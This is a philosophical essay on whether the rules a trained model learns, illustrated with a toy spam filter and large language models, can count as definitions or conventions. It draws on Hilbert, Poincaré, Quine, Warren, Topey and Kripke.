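# Whether the Implicit Rules of Learned AI Models Can Count as Definitions or Conventions

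## What a trained model contains, and what definitions and conventions are

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure has set using examples. To make a spam filter, for instance, an engineer runs the procedure on old messages that people have marked as wanted or unwanted. The resulting filter sorts new messages consistently enough that one can speak of a rule, such as sending messages full of links from strangers to the junk folder. That rule came from the examples and exists only in the numbers, since no programmer wrote it and no committee adopted it.

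Some rules, such as the definition of "bachelor" or the practice of driving on the right, have authority because people decided on them or habitually follow them. Observation cannot refute such rules. For example, interviewing bachelors could not show that the definition of "bachelor" is false. The question is whether the rule in the filter could also be impossible to refute in this way, although nobody has put it into words, or whether it is more like a finding about messages, which may be wrong.

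### Weights and training

Suppose the filter takes in two facts about each message: a, the number of links in it, and b, the number of times the recipient has written to the sender before. It computes

score = 2.1a − 0.7b + 0.3

and flags the message as unwanted when the score is above zero. The numbers 2.1, −0.7 and 0.3 are the filter's weights. (Engineers usually call the last one a bias, because it multiplies nothing, but training sets it in the same way.) A message with two links, from someone to whom the recipient has written once, scores 4.2 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 3.8, and the filter flags it. A message with one link, from someone to whom the recipient has written four times, scores 2.1 − 2.8 + 0.3 = −0.4 and goes through.

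Training gave the weights these values. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the procedure. A loss function measures how well the model does at its task, and an optimization algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. For example, suppose the recipient had marked that one-link message as unwanted. A common method first turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−score), so −0.4 becomes about 0.40. The right answer was 1, so the shortfall is 0.60. The method then changes each weight by the product of the shortfall, the input that the weight multiplies (1 for the bias), and a small step size, say 0.1. The new weights are 2.16, −0.46 and 0.36, and the same message now scores 0.68, so the filter flags it. The rule has changed for other messages too, and nobody has formulated either the old rule or the new one.

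With the original weights, someone could. The numbers of links and earlier messages are whole numbers, so the score is above zero exactly when b is at most three times a. The rule is therefore to flag a message unless the recipient has written to the sender more than three times for every link in it. We can deduce from that sentence, without testing any messages, that the filter flags every message from a sender to whom the recipient has never written, even if it has no links. The first message from a new doctor's office would therefore go to the junk folder. The rule is also distinct from the weights, because doubling all three, or lowering 0.3 to 0.2, leaves every verdict unchanged.

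A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, does the same sort of arithmetic on a much larger scale. It is a neural network, made of layers of nodes that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs, apply another function to the result and pass it on. The inputs to most of these sums are the results of earlier sums, to which no engineer gave a meaning such as "number of links". In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the full weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). According to the company's own description, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Reading them at one per second would take almost 89,000 years. A copy on the hosting site Hugging Face takes up 1.56 terabytes in 118 files. There is no equivalent, for a model this size, of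 the algebra that turned three weights into a sentence about links.

People write some of what goes into such a model. They choose the wiring, the training text and the loss function, which for a language model rewards good predictions of the next word or piece of a word. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for confusing the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Their survey includes a grammar test that compares the probabilities a model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Modern models are good at giving a higher probability to "are", which agrees with "keys", even with the singular "cabinet" in between. Programmers wrote the prediction objective, but this agreement pattern is a learned rule, which came from training.

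### Definitions, open and implicit

The clearest case of a rule that cannot be false is a stipulative definition, in which someone openly decides what a term will mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Once the word has that meaning, it is certain that raimexes are rational. Philosophers call such a sentence analytic, or true by definition, because its truth depends only on what its words mean. A definition that aims to capture how people already use a word, however, can be wrong if it doesn't fit their usage.

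A stipulation has this protection only if it meets two conditions. It has to settle how to use the new word, because a speaker has nothing else to go by. It also must not let anyone establish new facts about matters that people could already discuss without the word. For example, nobody can learn something about the moon from a stipulation, or use one to make Mercury larger than Venus.

A stipulation can also fix what a word refers to without giving the word a synonym. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone may introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for the man who committed certain murders without making the name mean "the man who committed those murders". It is still a fact about this man that he committed them, and that fact could have been otherwise. A mail company that introduces the word "suspect" for "whatever our filter flags" could be defining the word as a synonym for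 that phrase or only fixing what it refers to, and the company would have to say which.

Some terms are hard to define by an equivalent phrase. Hilbert (1950) begins *The Foundations of Geometry*, which is based on lectures from 1898 and 1899, with three systems of things. He calls them points, straight lines and planes, and lists axioms about them without explaining what a point is. One axiom is that two distinct points determine a straight line. Hilbert says the axioms of order "define the idea expressed by the word 'between'". According to these axioms, if B lies between A and C, it also lies between C and A, and of any three points on a line, exactly one lies between the other two. This is implicit definition, in which one fixes a term's meaning by accepting certain sentences that contain it.

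People disagreed from the start about how much the axioms fix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (2007) explains that the axioms define a structure, which any set of things has if the axioms are true of them. Hilbert wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege that if the axioms were true of love, law and chimney-sweep, Pythagoras' theorem would be true of them too. In one of Hilbert's own proofs, "point" stands for a pair of numbers. Frege granted that the axioms describe a general case that includes ordinary geometry, but he thought Hilbert had stopped talking about ordinary points. An implicit definition can therefore settle a great deal about how to reason with a word without settling what the word refers to.

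The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that the axioms of geometry are conventions, or "only definitions in disguise". He held that they cannot be experimental facts, because we experiment on physical bodies and never on ideal lines. If geometry described solid bodies, it would already be false, since no solid is perfectly rigid. Experiments guide our choice of axioms but do not determine it. For Poincaré, asking whether Euclid's geometry is true is like asking whether the metric system is true, and one geometry can only be more useful than another. Readers usually take Poincaré and Hilbert to hold the same view of axioms. Shipley's *Poincaré on the Foundation of Geometry in the Understanding* disputes this and reads Poincaré's axioms as assertions about groups of operations. On either reading, Poincaré compares geometry to the metric system.

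Axioms are sentences, and few people who understand the word "and" have ever endorsed an axiom about it. Warren, in *Logical Conventionalism*, therefore holds that the rules of inference people follow in using such words define them. Warren adds that stipulation achieves nothing by itself. Someone who announces that "dog" means cat, and then goes on talking as before, has changed no meanings, because meaning depends on regularities in use. This is the most promising argument for counting learned rules as definitions or conventions, since a language model's output shows many regularities in the use of words. But Warren writes about logic and the people who speak a language, so applying the argument to neural networks is an extrapolation. The philosopher W. V. Quine also doubted that unstated conventions can explain even human logic.

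### Conventions and mere regularities

A convention is a shared way of acting or speaking that could have been otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) contrasts driving on the right, which is a convention in the United States, with breathing, which is a mere regularity. Driving on the left would work just as well if everybody did it, but breathing has no such alternative. Philosophers disagree about what else a convention requires. David Lewis's well-known account bases conventions on what group members expect of one another, whereas Warren applies the word to the regularities in language that underlie such social conventions.

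A convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, needs an alternative that would have been about as good. It isn't enough that other examples would have given the filter a weight other than 2.1, since a thermometer's reading could also have been different. Training selects better weights over worse ones, using a loss function that counts errors against the marks that people gave. Some freedom remains. The filter could have ended up with 0.2 in place of 0.3 without any change to its rule. More interestingly, two sets of weights may do equally well on everything in training but give different results for messages unlike any in the examples, and the chance choice of starting numbers may determine which set the engineer ends up with. The resulting rule is about as arbitrary as the side of the road, though nothing yet makes it shared.

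### Three senses of "stated"

The complaint that a model's rule has never been stated can mean that the rule isn't recorded in any notation, that people haven't formulated it in words or symbols they can understand, apply and reason from, or that no one with the standing to do so has put it forward as a standard for others to follow. A speed-limit sign records a rule, formulates it and sets it as a standard, but a rule can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. Kepler's laws are formulations that people reason from, but they don't set a standard for planets to follow. A parent who tells a child to behave like her sister sets a standard without formulating it.

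A weights file only records the rule. Anybody with the file and enough hardware can compute the model's output for any input, but only one input at a time. A reader can tell at a glance from the sentence about links and earlier messages that strangers never get through, but nobody can tell at a glance from a file of 2.8 trillion numbers what the model will do with strangers. Researchers have recovered pieces of such rules. Millière and Buckner mention work that identified the parts of a network responsible for subject–verb agreement, and a description of those parts begins to be a stated rule in the sense that people can reason from it. The file also doesn't set a standard. Moonshot AI published its weights so that people could run and modify the model, and permission to use the model doesn't make its outputs correct by declaration.

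### Three claims, and what would follow from them

To ask whether a model's rule is "a definition or a convention" is to run together claims that need different evidence:

1. A model's rule can define a term for the people who use the model.
2. Something is true by definition for the model itself.
3. Several agents, whether models alone or models and people, share a convention.

The mail company makes the first claim true, or tries to, when its terms of service define a "suspect message" as any message the filter flags. People supply this definition, and the filter need not understand it. Truth by definition is harder to establish for the model itself. The small filter contains no words, so nothing in it could be true in virtue of meaning. A language model does produce sentences. It may complete "bachelors are" with "unmarried" very consistently, but it may complete a commonplace about the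 weather just as consistently, so one would have to find a difference in how the network processes the two. Two companies that run copies of one file will agree about every message, but this agreement is no more a shared convention than the fact that everyone breathes. It arises because each copy has the same cause inside it, and changing one copy would not change the other.

If the filter's rule did have the standing of a definition, it could not be mistaken. The letter from the doctor's office, with no links and no earlier correspondence, scores 0.3 and so counts as suspect. That is an error if the rule is a finding about which messages people do not want, but if the rule defines "suspect", the letter is suspect by definition. The recipient could then object that the word is useless, much as Poincaré lets us call one geometry less useful than another, but not that the verdict is false.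 Warren similarly holds that once we have adopted rules of logic, we cannot legitimately ask whether they lead from truths to truths, because meaning is not something outside our usage that the usage has to match.

Knowing the rule would then require no evidence about the world. On Warren's account, speakers are automatically warranted in using the rules that determine their words' meanings, without needing support from experience. A company can therefore stipulate that suspect messages score above zero, and it might like having no error rate to measure. But it can't establish by stipulation that suspect messages are unwanted, let alone fraudulent, and anyone who deletes mail or closes accounts because of the word "suspect" is relying on one of those claims.

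A learned rule is also harder to discover than the meaning of the invented word "raimex." Whoever introduced the word knows its meaning because they defined it, but the engineer who trained the filter does not know its rule just from having trained it. The engineer can work out the rule with a little algebra if there are three weights, but with 2.8 trillion has to experiment on the model, and experiments can mislead. So even if a learned rule were true by definition, people would still need evidence about the model, if not about the messages, to find out what the definition was.

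## Whether there can be conventions that nobody has stated

Nobody has put the rule of a large model into words, so it can be a convention only if conventions can exist before anyone states them. Philosophers argued about unstated conventions long before there were trained models, because they wanted to explain logic and arithmetic. We know that 5 + 7 = 12 without checking it against observation. Becker's *The Themes of Quine's Philosophy* describes how awkward this was for empiricists, who hold that all knowledge comes from experience. John Stuart Mill thought we learn arithmetic by generalizing, for instance from putting five praying mantises together with seven others and counting twelve. But if some of the mantises then ate the others and fewer than twelve were left, nobody would conclude that 5 + 7 is not 12. Conventionalism seemed to offer a better explanation, which was that such statements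 are true because of conventions about words, so anyone who knows the language can know them.

In *Truth by Convention*, Quine (1936) concluded that people could not have created logic by stating conventions, and he doubted that unstated conventions would explain anything.

### The regress

Quine first sets definitions aside, because a definition only abbreviates. The definition of "kilometer" lets us rewrite "The road is two thousand meters long" as "The road is two kilometers long", but the new sentence is true only if the old one was. Basic logic would need a more powerful kind of convention, which gives words such as "if" and "not" their meaning by declaring certain sentences that contain them true. This is implicit definition, applied to logic. If somebody disputes one of the chosen sentences, we can always answer that they use the word differently. Quine's argument that logic cannot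 come entirely from such declarations has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many logical truths. "If time is money then time is money" is one, and every other statement yields another of the same form.
2. Nobody can declare infinitely many sentences true one by one, so the conventions must be general, each covering all sentences of some form.
3. Applying a general convention to a particular sentence takes an inference.
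4. That inference uses the very logic that the conventions were going to create.

The last step is the least obvious, and one round of the reasoning makes it clearer. Slightly simplified, one of Quine's conventions is:

Whatever statements x and y may be, if x is true and "If x then y" is true, then y is to be true.

Suppose other conventions have already made two particular statements true, P and "If P then Q". For these statements, the convention comes to this:

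If P is true and "If P then Q" is true, then Q is to be true.

Both statements are true, so we conclude that Q is to be true. In doing so, we have moved from an if-sentence and its first half to its second half. But our permission to reason in that way should have come from the convention, so we have to apply the convention again. This time x is the whole statement that P and "If P then Q" are true, and y is the statement that Q is to be true. The result is a longer if-sentence whose first half is again true, and getting to its second half takes another step of the same kind. However often we apply the convention, there is one more inference to justify. (Going from "whatever statements x and y may be" to this particular P and Q also takes an inference, and a convention about "whatever" would run into the same trouble.)

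In a footnote, Quine cites Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, that if the first two statements are true, the sides are equal. The Tortoise grants it, but now he wants a reason to go from the three premises to the conclusion. Achilles writes down that reason as a fourth premise, and the same thing happens again. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps. Adding premises does not help Achilles, because he needs the Tortoise to draw the conclusion, and no list of premises includes the act of drawing it.

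Fox (2010), in *Quine's Master Argument*, points out that Quine treats two difficulties as one. People would have to infer things from the conventions, and they would also have to understand them. The convention above contains "if", "and" and "whatever", so someone for whom these words had no meaning yet could not understand it. A definition of "or" in terms of "if" and "not" avoids this problem, because people can do without "or" until they understand the other words. They cannot do without "if" in the same way, because they need it to state the conventions.

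### Conventions adopted in behaviour

Quine describes the possibility that people adopt conventions by behaving in certain ways and formulate them later, if they care to, just as they speak a language before anyone writes its grammar. The regress would then never begin, because nobody would have to infer anything from a general statement at the start. Quine concedes that this account fits what we actually do.

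More recent work on the regress supports this solution. Saul Kripke argued in 1974 that nobody can adopt a basic law of logic as a hypothesis and then draw its consequences, because doing so already takes logic. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the “Adoption Problem” and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, ask what following a rule would have to involve for this to be a problem. A chess player may check the four conditions for castling and infer that she is allowed to castle. But a tennis player who has decided to come to the net after his first serve and to stay back after his second does not seem to infer anything during the rally. If following a rule always took an inference, and every inference meant following a rule, nobody could ever finish an inference. So people must apply some rules without inferring what to do. Some philosophers go further and hold that following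 a rule is just having the right sort of disposition to conform to it. Boghossian and Wright do not take a position on that, but they see no obvious difficulty in a community that is somehow caused to "slip, unguided, into an inferential practice".

Rules that people try to adopt by reading them still face a difficulty. Boghossian and Wright discuss a fictional Harry, who has some understanding of "all" but does not infer "This swan is white" from "All swans are white". Telling him that he may make this kind of inference from all sentences of that form will not help, because he understands the "all" in this advice in his old way. If his habits change after he hears the advice, something other than its content must have changed them.

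None of these philosophers was writing about neural networks, but training is a clear case of slipping into a practice unguided. Take a single node with two inputs, one for a bell and one for a light, each equal to 1 when on and 0 when off. Suppose that training has given it the weights 1, 1 and −1.5, so that it computes

score = bell + light − 1.5

and sends a signal when the score is above zero. With both on, the score is 0.5 and the node sends a signal. With only one on, the score is −0.5, and with neither it is −1.5. The node conforms to the rule for "and", although nothing in it states that rule.

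The regress does not arise here, because the node does not use its weights as premises. The closest thing in this example to the notebook in Carroll's dialogue is the file that stores the weights. The numbers in it have no effect until a machine does arithmetic with them, and adding more numbers would not change that. People wrote the program that carries out the arithmetic, but its instructions do not mention bells or lights. The same is true of the mail filter and of a large language model. An instruction typed into a language model is different, but Harry's case suggests that it could not teach the model an inference the model needs in order to apply it, whereas further training could.

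The example of the bell and the light comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who observed that one could train a dog to bark only when a bell rings and a light shines, without supposing that the dog has the concept of conjunction. Dummett hoped to show that his explanation of "and" was not circular, although it contained the word. Fox considers the dog irrelevant to this, because a person who did not already understand "and" would learn nothing from the explanation. The example does show that a dog, or a node with three weights, can conform to a rule without meaning anything by its bark or its signal.

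### An idle label

Quine doubts that this way out works. People might agree that "Cambridge" by itself refers to the city in England, and that earlier agreement would explain how they then use the name. But if people adopt a convention only by behaving in a certain way, it is hard to say what adopting it consists in, because they might behave in much the same way without any convention. Quine warns that if conventions need not be deliberate or explicit, we risk reducing the notion of convention to "an idle label". People firmly accept the truths of logic, and it is unclear what we add by saying that they accept them by convention.

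Earlier in the essay, he shows how easy it is to supply conventions after the fact. One truth about the expression "later than" is that nothing is later than itself. We could find a few general principles from which all the truths about "later than" follow, and declare those principles true by convention. We could then do the same for "body", "mass", "energy" and the terms of the other sciences. We could even include hypotheses that are only probable, since people revise conventions when new observations make it convenient. So if "true by convention" means only that somebody could write down conventions that yield the accepted truths, it applies to physics as much as to logic.

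The same reasoning applies to the mail filter, whose rule we stated in a sentence about links and earlier messages. The mail company could adopt that sentence as a convention, and the filter would sort mail as before. But an observatory could also adopt Kepler's laws as conventions, and that would not show that the planets had been following a convention. So being able to state a learned rule afterwards is no evidence that it was already a convention.

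A language model is more exposed to the complaint than a community of speakers, because its training does not separate conventions from facts. When the model fails to predict the next word, the loss does not depend on whether its preferred word would have been ungrammatical, contradicted the previous sentence or named the wrong capital of Australia. Later training on people's ratings can reward some kinds of correctness more than others, but a rating does not usually record whether an answer was wrong about words or about the world. So the model's history contains no event like the agreement about Cambridge. If the distinction exists in the trained model, researchers have to find it in what the model does or in how it does it.

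### Rules of use

Warren thinks conventions are rules of use, which speakers seldom choose and need not represent to themselves. Quine's regress argument depends on the assumption that conventions must be explicit stipulations, which Warren considers absurd. As Warren's "dog" example showed, a stipulation has no effect unless usage changes.

Warren claims that these rules fully explain the facts of logic. The sentence "Snow is white" is true partly because of what its words mean and partly because of the color of snow. Warren holds that the color of snow plays no part in making "Snow is white or it is not" true, and that the rules for "or" and "not" explain its truth completely. Sider, in *Warren's Conventionalism*, questions the word "fully". Warren says he means explanation in the ordinary sense, but ordinary explanations leave a lot out. We say that a match lit because someone struck it,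 and take the other necessary conditions for granted. If an explanation of logic by conventions similarly takes some logic for granted, the conventions have not explained all of logic.

Warren (2017), in *Revisiting Quine on Truth by Convention*, compares implicit conventions with the rules that linguists attribute to speakers, to show that they are more than a label. In 1958, Jean Berko tested whether children had such rules by showing them a picture of an imaginary creature, which she called a "wug", and then a picture of two. The children said "wugs", a plural they could never have heard, which is explained by a rule for forming plurals rather than a memorized list. Warren argues that the same method justifies attributing rules of inference to people, and that such rules distinguish what is conventional from what people merely accept firmly. For example, someone who has the rule for "and"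 can join any two sentences, including new ones, whereas a firm belief that Paris is the capital of France concerns only that one sentence.

This method works for neural networks as well as for children. Researchers can give a language model invented words and check whether its inferences are still correct. If they are, a memorized list is a poor explanation. Warren also allows that a theory of rules may explain behaviour by approximating a true theory that contains no rules, which helps anyone who wants to attribute rules to a system made of weighted sums.

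But the method only distinguishes rules from lists, and a rule need not be a convention. The mail filter applies its rule to messages it has never processed. A farmer who has learned that dark clouds bring rain will apply this to new clouds, but it is still a belief about weather. To show that a rule covering new cases is a convention, Warren needs his further claim that rules of inference determine what logical words mean, and that any rules that do so are automatically valid.

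In its unrestricted form, this claim has consequences that many philosophers reject. Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", whose rules allow one to infer "A tonk B" from any statement A, and to infer B from "A tonk B". With these rules, one can start from "Snow is white", infer "Snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", and then infer "The moon is made of cheese". According to Sider, Warren accepts that every sentence would be true in a language with such rules, and adds that the sentences would no longer mean what they used to.

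Suppose that a language model regularly infers "It rained" from "If it rained, the street is wet" and "The street is wet". In English this is a fallacy, because somebody may have washed the street. But if the model's own regularities determine the meaning of its words, the inference is valid in the model's language, and its "if" means something different from ours. Warren similarly says that people who have adopted different rules for "not" are not automatically making a mistake. However, someone who reads the model's output will read it as English and may believe that it rained. For that reader's purposes the model has made a mistake. Calling it a mistake treats English speakers' rules of use as the ones that matter, and the model as conforming, well or badly, to other people's conventions.

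Warren's account depends on a community. Sider describes the rules as dispositions implicit in a community's usage. Warren's 2017 paper assumes for simplicity that everyone in the community follows the same rules of inference, and adds in a note that in practice this may happen only because ordinary speakers defer to experts. A single model has dispositions but no fellow speakers whose usage could correct its own, unless we count the people who wrote its training text, and their conventions are already in place. David Lewis's account is even harder to apply to one model, because it also requires the members of a group to expect things of one another. One could still say that a model has rules of use, but there is little support here for saying that its departures from English are new conventions and not errors.

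Another question is whether following a rule of use includes following the rules derived from it. Suppose the basic rules for "and" allow us to join two statements and to separate them again. It follows that we may go from "P and Q" to "Q and P". Critics of implicit conventionalism ask what makes this follow, if not some logic that no convention created. Warren answers that nothing extra is involved, because the dispositions that amount to following the basic rules also amount to following the derived rule indirectly. This is plausible for people who can take the separating and joining steps one after the other. A network that separates "P and Q" correctly may still fail to produce "Q and P" from it, so only a test can show whether it has both dispositions.

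Golan, in *An Argument from Proof Theory against Implicit Conventionalism*, argues that implicit conventionalists have not stated their view precisely enough, because they leave open what to say about rules that are admissible but not derivable. A rule is derivable if steps of the basic rules lead from its premises to its conclusion. It is admissible if adding it would not let anyone prove anything new. Suppose the basic rules are that 0 is a number and that if n is a number, so is n + 1. The rule "if n + 1 is a number, so is n" is admissible, because it leads only to numbers that the basic rules already reach. It is not derivable, because the basic rules never go from a number to a smaller one. Anyone who studies a model faces a practical version of this problem. A pattern may hold throughout the model's output even though no step in the model's processing corresponds to it, and it is unclear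 whether such a pattern should count as one of the model's rules.

### A doubt that applies to everyone

Topey, in *Linguistic Convention and Worldly Fact*, gives a different defense of implicit conventions, which is that many other theories need them too. Quine complained that we cannot separate what people accept by convention from what they merely find obvious. But many philosophers who reject conventionalism still think that words get their meanings partly because speakers implicitly accept certain sentences. They need the same distinction, since otherwise every obvious truth would help to fix the meanings of the words in it. Paul Horwich, for example, who is not a conventionalist, has proposed a test for which dispositions fix meaning, and if his test works, conventionalists can use it too.

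So it would be inconsistent to dismiss implicit conventions in models because of Quine's doubt while relying on them for people. However, Topey's point is much weaker as a positive argument when applied to models. We are confident that people mean things by their words. If meaning depends on implicit acceptance, there must be some difference between accepting a sentence by convention and finding it obvious, even if nobody has yet described the difference well. We cannot start with the same confidence about a language model, because part of the dispute is whether its words have any meaning apart from what readers give them. The argument does not apply to the mail filter at all, because the filter has no words.

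People who disagree over a convention can sometimes appeal to what the parties intended, as they could with "Cambridge". We can't settle disagreements about a language model's conventions this way, because there is no agreement that it has intentions, let alone what they are. An account of its conventions would therefore have to rely on its dispositions and internal workings. Warren's account comes closest to doing this, because it starts from patterns of use. But it also relies on notions such as inferring, accepting and rejecting, and it is disputable whether printing a sentence counts as accepting it.

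### Whether a convention can make a sentence true

Most critics of conventionalism rely on a simpler objection than Quine's. They argue that conventions can determine what a sentence means, but whether it is true depends on the world. Topey calls this the objection from worldly fact and illustrates it with the sentence "All vixens are foxes". The sentence is true partly because all vixens are foxes. That is a fact about animals, and facts about our conventions don't fully explain it. Conventions alone therefore can't fully explain why the sentence is true.

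Warren replies that two things can necessarily go together without having the same explanation. Even if the sentence is true exactly when vixens are foxes, conventions might explain why the sentence is true without explaining anything about vixens. Sider finds this unsatisfying, because a conventionalist surely wants to explain why snow is either white or not white, as well as why a certain sentence is true. Topey agrees that more is necessary, because conventionalism was attractive as a way to explain how we get such things right without observation. Someone can know that a Spanish sentence is true because a bilingual friend says so, without knowing what it means. Similarly, explaining how we know that sentences are true would not explain how we know about vixens. Topey therefore concludes that conventionalists must reject a different part of the objection and say that conventions fully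 explain the fact that all vixens are foxes.

Topey argues that conventionalism does not imply that vixens would stop being foxes if we changed our vocabulary. If people had used the word "vixen" for female goats, the sentence "All vixens are goats" would have been true in their language. But we are describing that situation in our language, so we should say that vixens would still have been foxes. Conventionalists add only that "All vixens are goats" would have been true in that situation whatever else the world was like.

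The view also does not imply that the world is a product of our minds. Conventions can answer only questions that observation and other unproblematic sources of knowledge leave open. Topey pictures them as adding structure to material that exists independently of us. He does not claim to have shown that conventionalism is true. It still needs a plausible theory of meaning on which conventions can explain such facts, which he leaves for later work.

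Restricting conventions to questions that observation leaves open excludes most learned rules. The recipient of the letter from the doctor's office can say whether she wanted it, and no convention, stated or unstated, could change that. Likewise, when a model predicts which borrowers will repay their loans or which tumors will grow, people can eventually observe the outcome. Better candidates are patterns in how a language model uses words such as "and" or "vixen", where there may be nothing to observe apart from the usage.

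Even with these words, a convention of the model's own would explain little. Topey appeals to conventions to explain why people are reliable about matters they cannot check by observation. A language model is also reliable about vixens, but this is because it was trained to match text written by people who use "vixen" only for female foxes. Explaining those people's reliability may require conventions, but explaining the model's does not require a second set. It would be different if a model consistently used a word in one way when that word appeared nowhere in its training text or instructions, because nobody else's usage could then explain the pattern.

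## What makes a rule the one the model follows

Any finite record of behaviour fits many rules. Suppose the mail filter has sorted a thousand messages, none with more than fifty links. Its verdicts fit the rule we worked out earlier, which flags a message unless the recipient has written to the sender more than three times for every link. They also fit a rule that agrees with this one up to fifty links and lets through every message with more. The filter has only three weights, so a little algebra excludes the second rule. Nobody can do the same algebra for a person or a large language model, and some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about which rule either one follows. If there is no such fact, it makes little sense to ask whether the model's rule is a convention, because the model has no single rule.

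### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke made this doubt famous in 1982 with an argument that he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though he did not expect Wittgenstein to approve of all his formulations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out his example. Someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now she has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a different function, quus:

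x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and he doesn't question her memory. He asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. That fact must also explain why she ought to answer 125, because a meaningful word has correct and incorrect uses.

One could reply that she was disposed all along to answer 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* calls this reductive dispositionalism and lists it as one of the two most widely discussed direct replies. Kripke's sceptic has three objections to it. First, our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so no disposition distinguishes addition from a function that gives 5 for those numbers. We might ask what she would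 answer if she had a bigger brain and a longer life, but nobody knows, and she might go insane. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6, we want to say that she adds badly, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing something else. Third, and most basic in Kripke's view, the fact that she will give an answer doesn't make it the answer she should give.

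The other direct reply treats the fact that the speaker means addition as basic, so that no other facts can explain it. Kripke called this reply desperate. It helps even less with models, because it relies on the speaker's direct awareness of what she means.

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about an individual determines which rule she is following, and appeals to the community instead. We may say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. This makes group agreement essential to meaning, much as it is to convention.

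### Machines that fall from the sky

Kripke thought that the problem of what makes a rule the one a person follows also arises for machines, even though one can open a machine and find a mechanism for adding. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs his reasons from a 1984 lecture. Kripke was criticizing functionalism, the theory that mental states resemble the states of a running computer program, and he asked what makes something a program for multiplication.

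A real machine can't give the product of any two numbers, because it has limited storage and will fail on numbers that are long enough, so this can't be what makes multiplication the rule it follows. Saying instead that the machine carries out an abstract program, which has no such limits, leaves another problem, because physical machines carry out abstract programs imperfectly. They make occasional errors and eventually break down, so everything a machine ever does will also fit some other function. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero for the rest.

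Kripke rejects the natural reply that the machine would always give the product if it did not malfunction. He answers that malfunctioning is not a physical property, which Burgess considers the most important point in the lecture. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, so the same event can be a malfunction relative to one program and correct relative to another.

Suppose, for example, that the mail filter runs on a machine that keeps only three significant digits of every number. A message arrives with 1,000 links, from a sender the recipient has written to 3,001 times. The formula gives 2,100 − 2,100.7 + 0.3 = −0.4, so the message should go through. But the machine stores 3,001 as 3,000, gets 0.3 and flags the message. This is an error if the machine is supposed to compute the formula exactly, but not if it is supposed to compute it in three-digit arithmetic.

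People can usually settle which rule a machine follows by asking what its designer meant it to do. *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (Tanswell and Berg, 2025) gives the example of early Pentium processors, which divided certain large numbers incorrectly. The chips did what their circuits were wired to do, but everyone agreed that they were faulty because the manufacturer had meant them to divide. If such a chip had fallen from the sky, in Kripke's phrase, we could not say whether it was dividing incorrectly or computing some other function correctly.

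*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual explanation of how a physical system computes a function survives Kripke's criticisms and is not circular. If so, even a chip that fell from the sky may compute one definite function, though whether it ought to compute that function is a separate question.

### Why a learned model is harder

A trained model is in one way an easier case than a person. Its weights determine its output for every input it can take. (More precisely, a language model's weights determine the probability of each possible next word, and the surrounding program then picks one, with or without randomness.) Input length is limited, so a complete table of inputs and outputs exists in principle, though nobody could print it. For a person, we would have to speculate about what they would do with a bigger brain and a longer life.

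But the table contains only what the model will output. We need a standard to say what it should output, and neither of the two obvious candidates identifies a learned rule. One is the program that people did write, which multiplies and adds the numbers in the network. A hardware fault can make the machine depart from that program. But if a model prints "68 + 57 = 5" and every multiplication was correct, nothing has malfunctioned by this standard.

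The other possible standard is what the developers wanted, such as correct sums or a mailbox free of junk. By this standard the answer 5 is certainly an error. But the engineer who wanted to catch unwanted mail had no view about the filter's rule of three earlier messages per link. Her intention lets us call the filter's verdict on the letter from the doctor's office a mistake, but it doesn't make that rule the one the filter is supposed to carry out, because she would have been just as happy with any other rule that caught the junk.

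According to Tanswell and Berg, earlier models such as GPT-3.5 could not reliably do basic calculations with numbers of more than three digits, though current models do much better. GPT-3.5 may have been adding and making mistakes when the numbers got long, or it may have been following a different rule that agrees with addition only for short numbers. If a pocket calculator behaved like this, we could ask the manufacturer what it was designed to compute. We can't do that for GPT-3.5, because nobody chose a purpose for each of its weights. We can only look for something inside the network that favours one description over the other.

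### Fitting and guiding

The linguist Noam Chomsky explained people's command of grammar by tacit knowledge of rules they cannot state. Quine objected in 1970 that behaviour can fit a rule without the rule guiding it. In his sense, a rule guides a speaker only if she knows it and can state it. Different sets of grammatical rules may fit the same sentences, and if the speaker cannot state any of them, it is unclear what would make one set the one she follows.

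*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) mentions an image classifier for which the distinction mattered in practice. The classifier correctly labelled pictures of horses, so its behaviour fitted the expected rule. Researchers then found that it relied on a watermark for some of these pictures. All the horse pictures in the training set had the watermark, and the tests had not revealed the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection. The classifier could state neither rule, yet there was clearly a sense in which the watermark, and not the horse, explained the label for those pictures.

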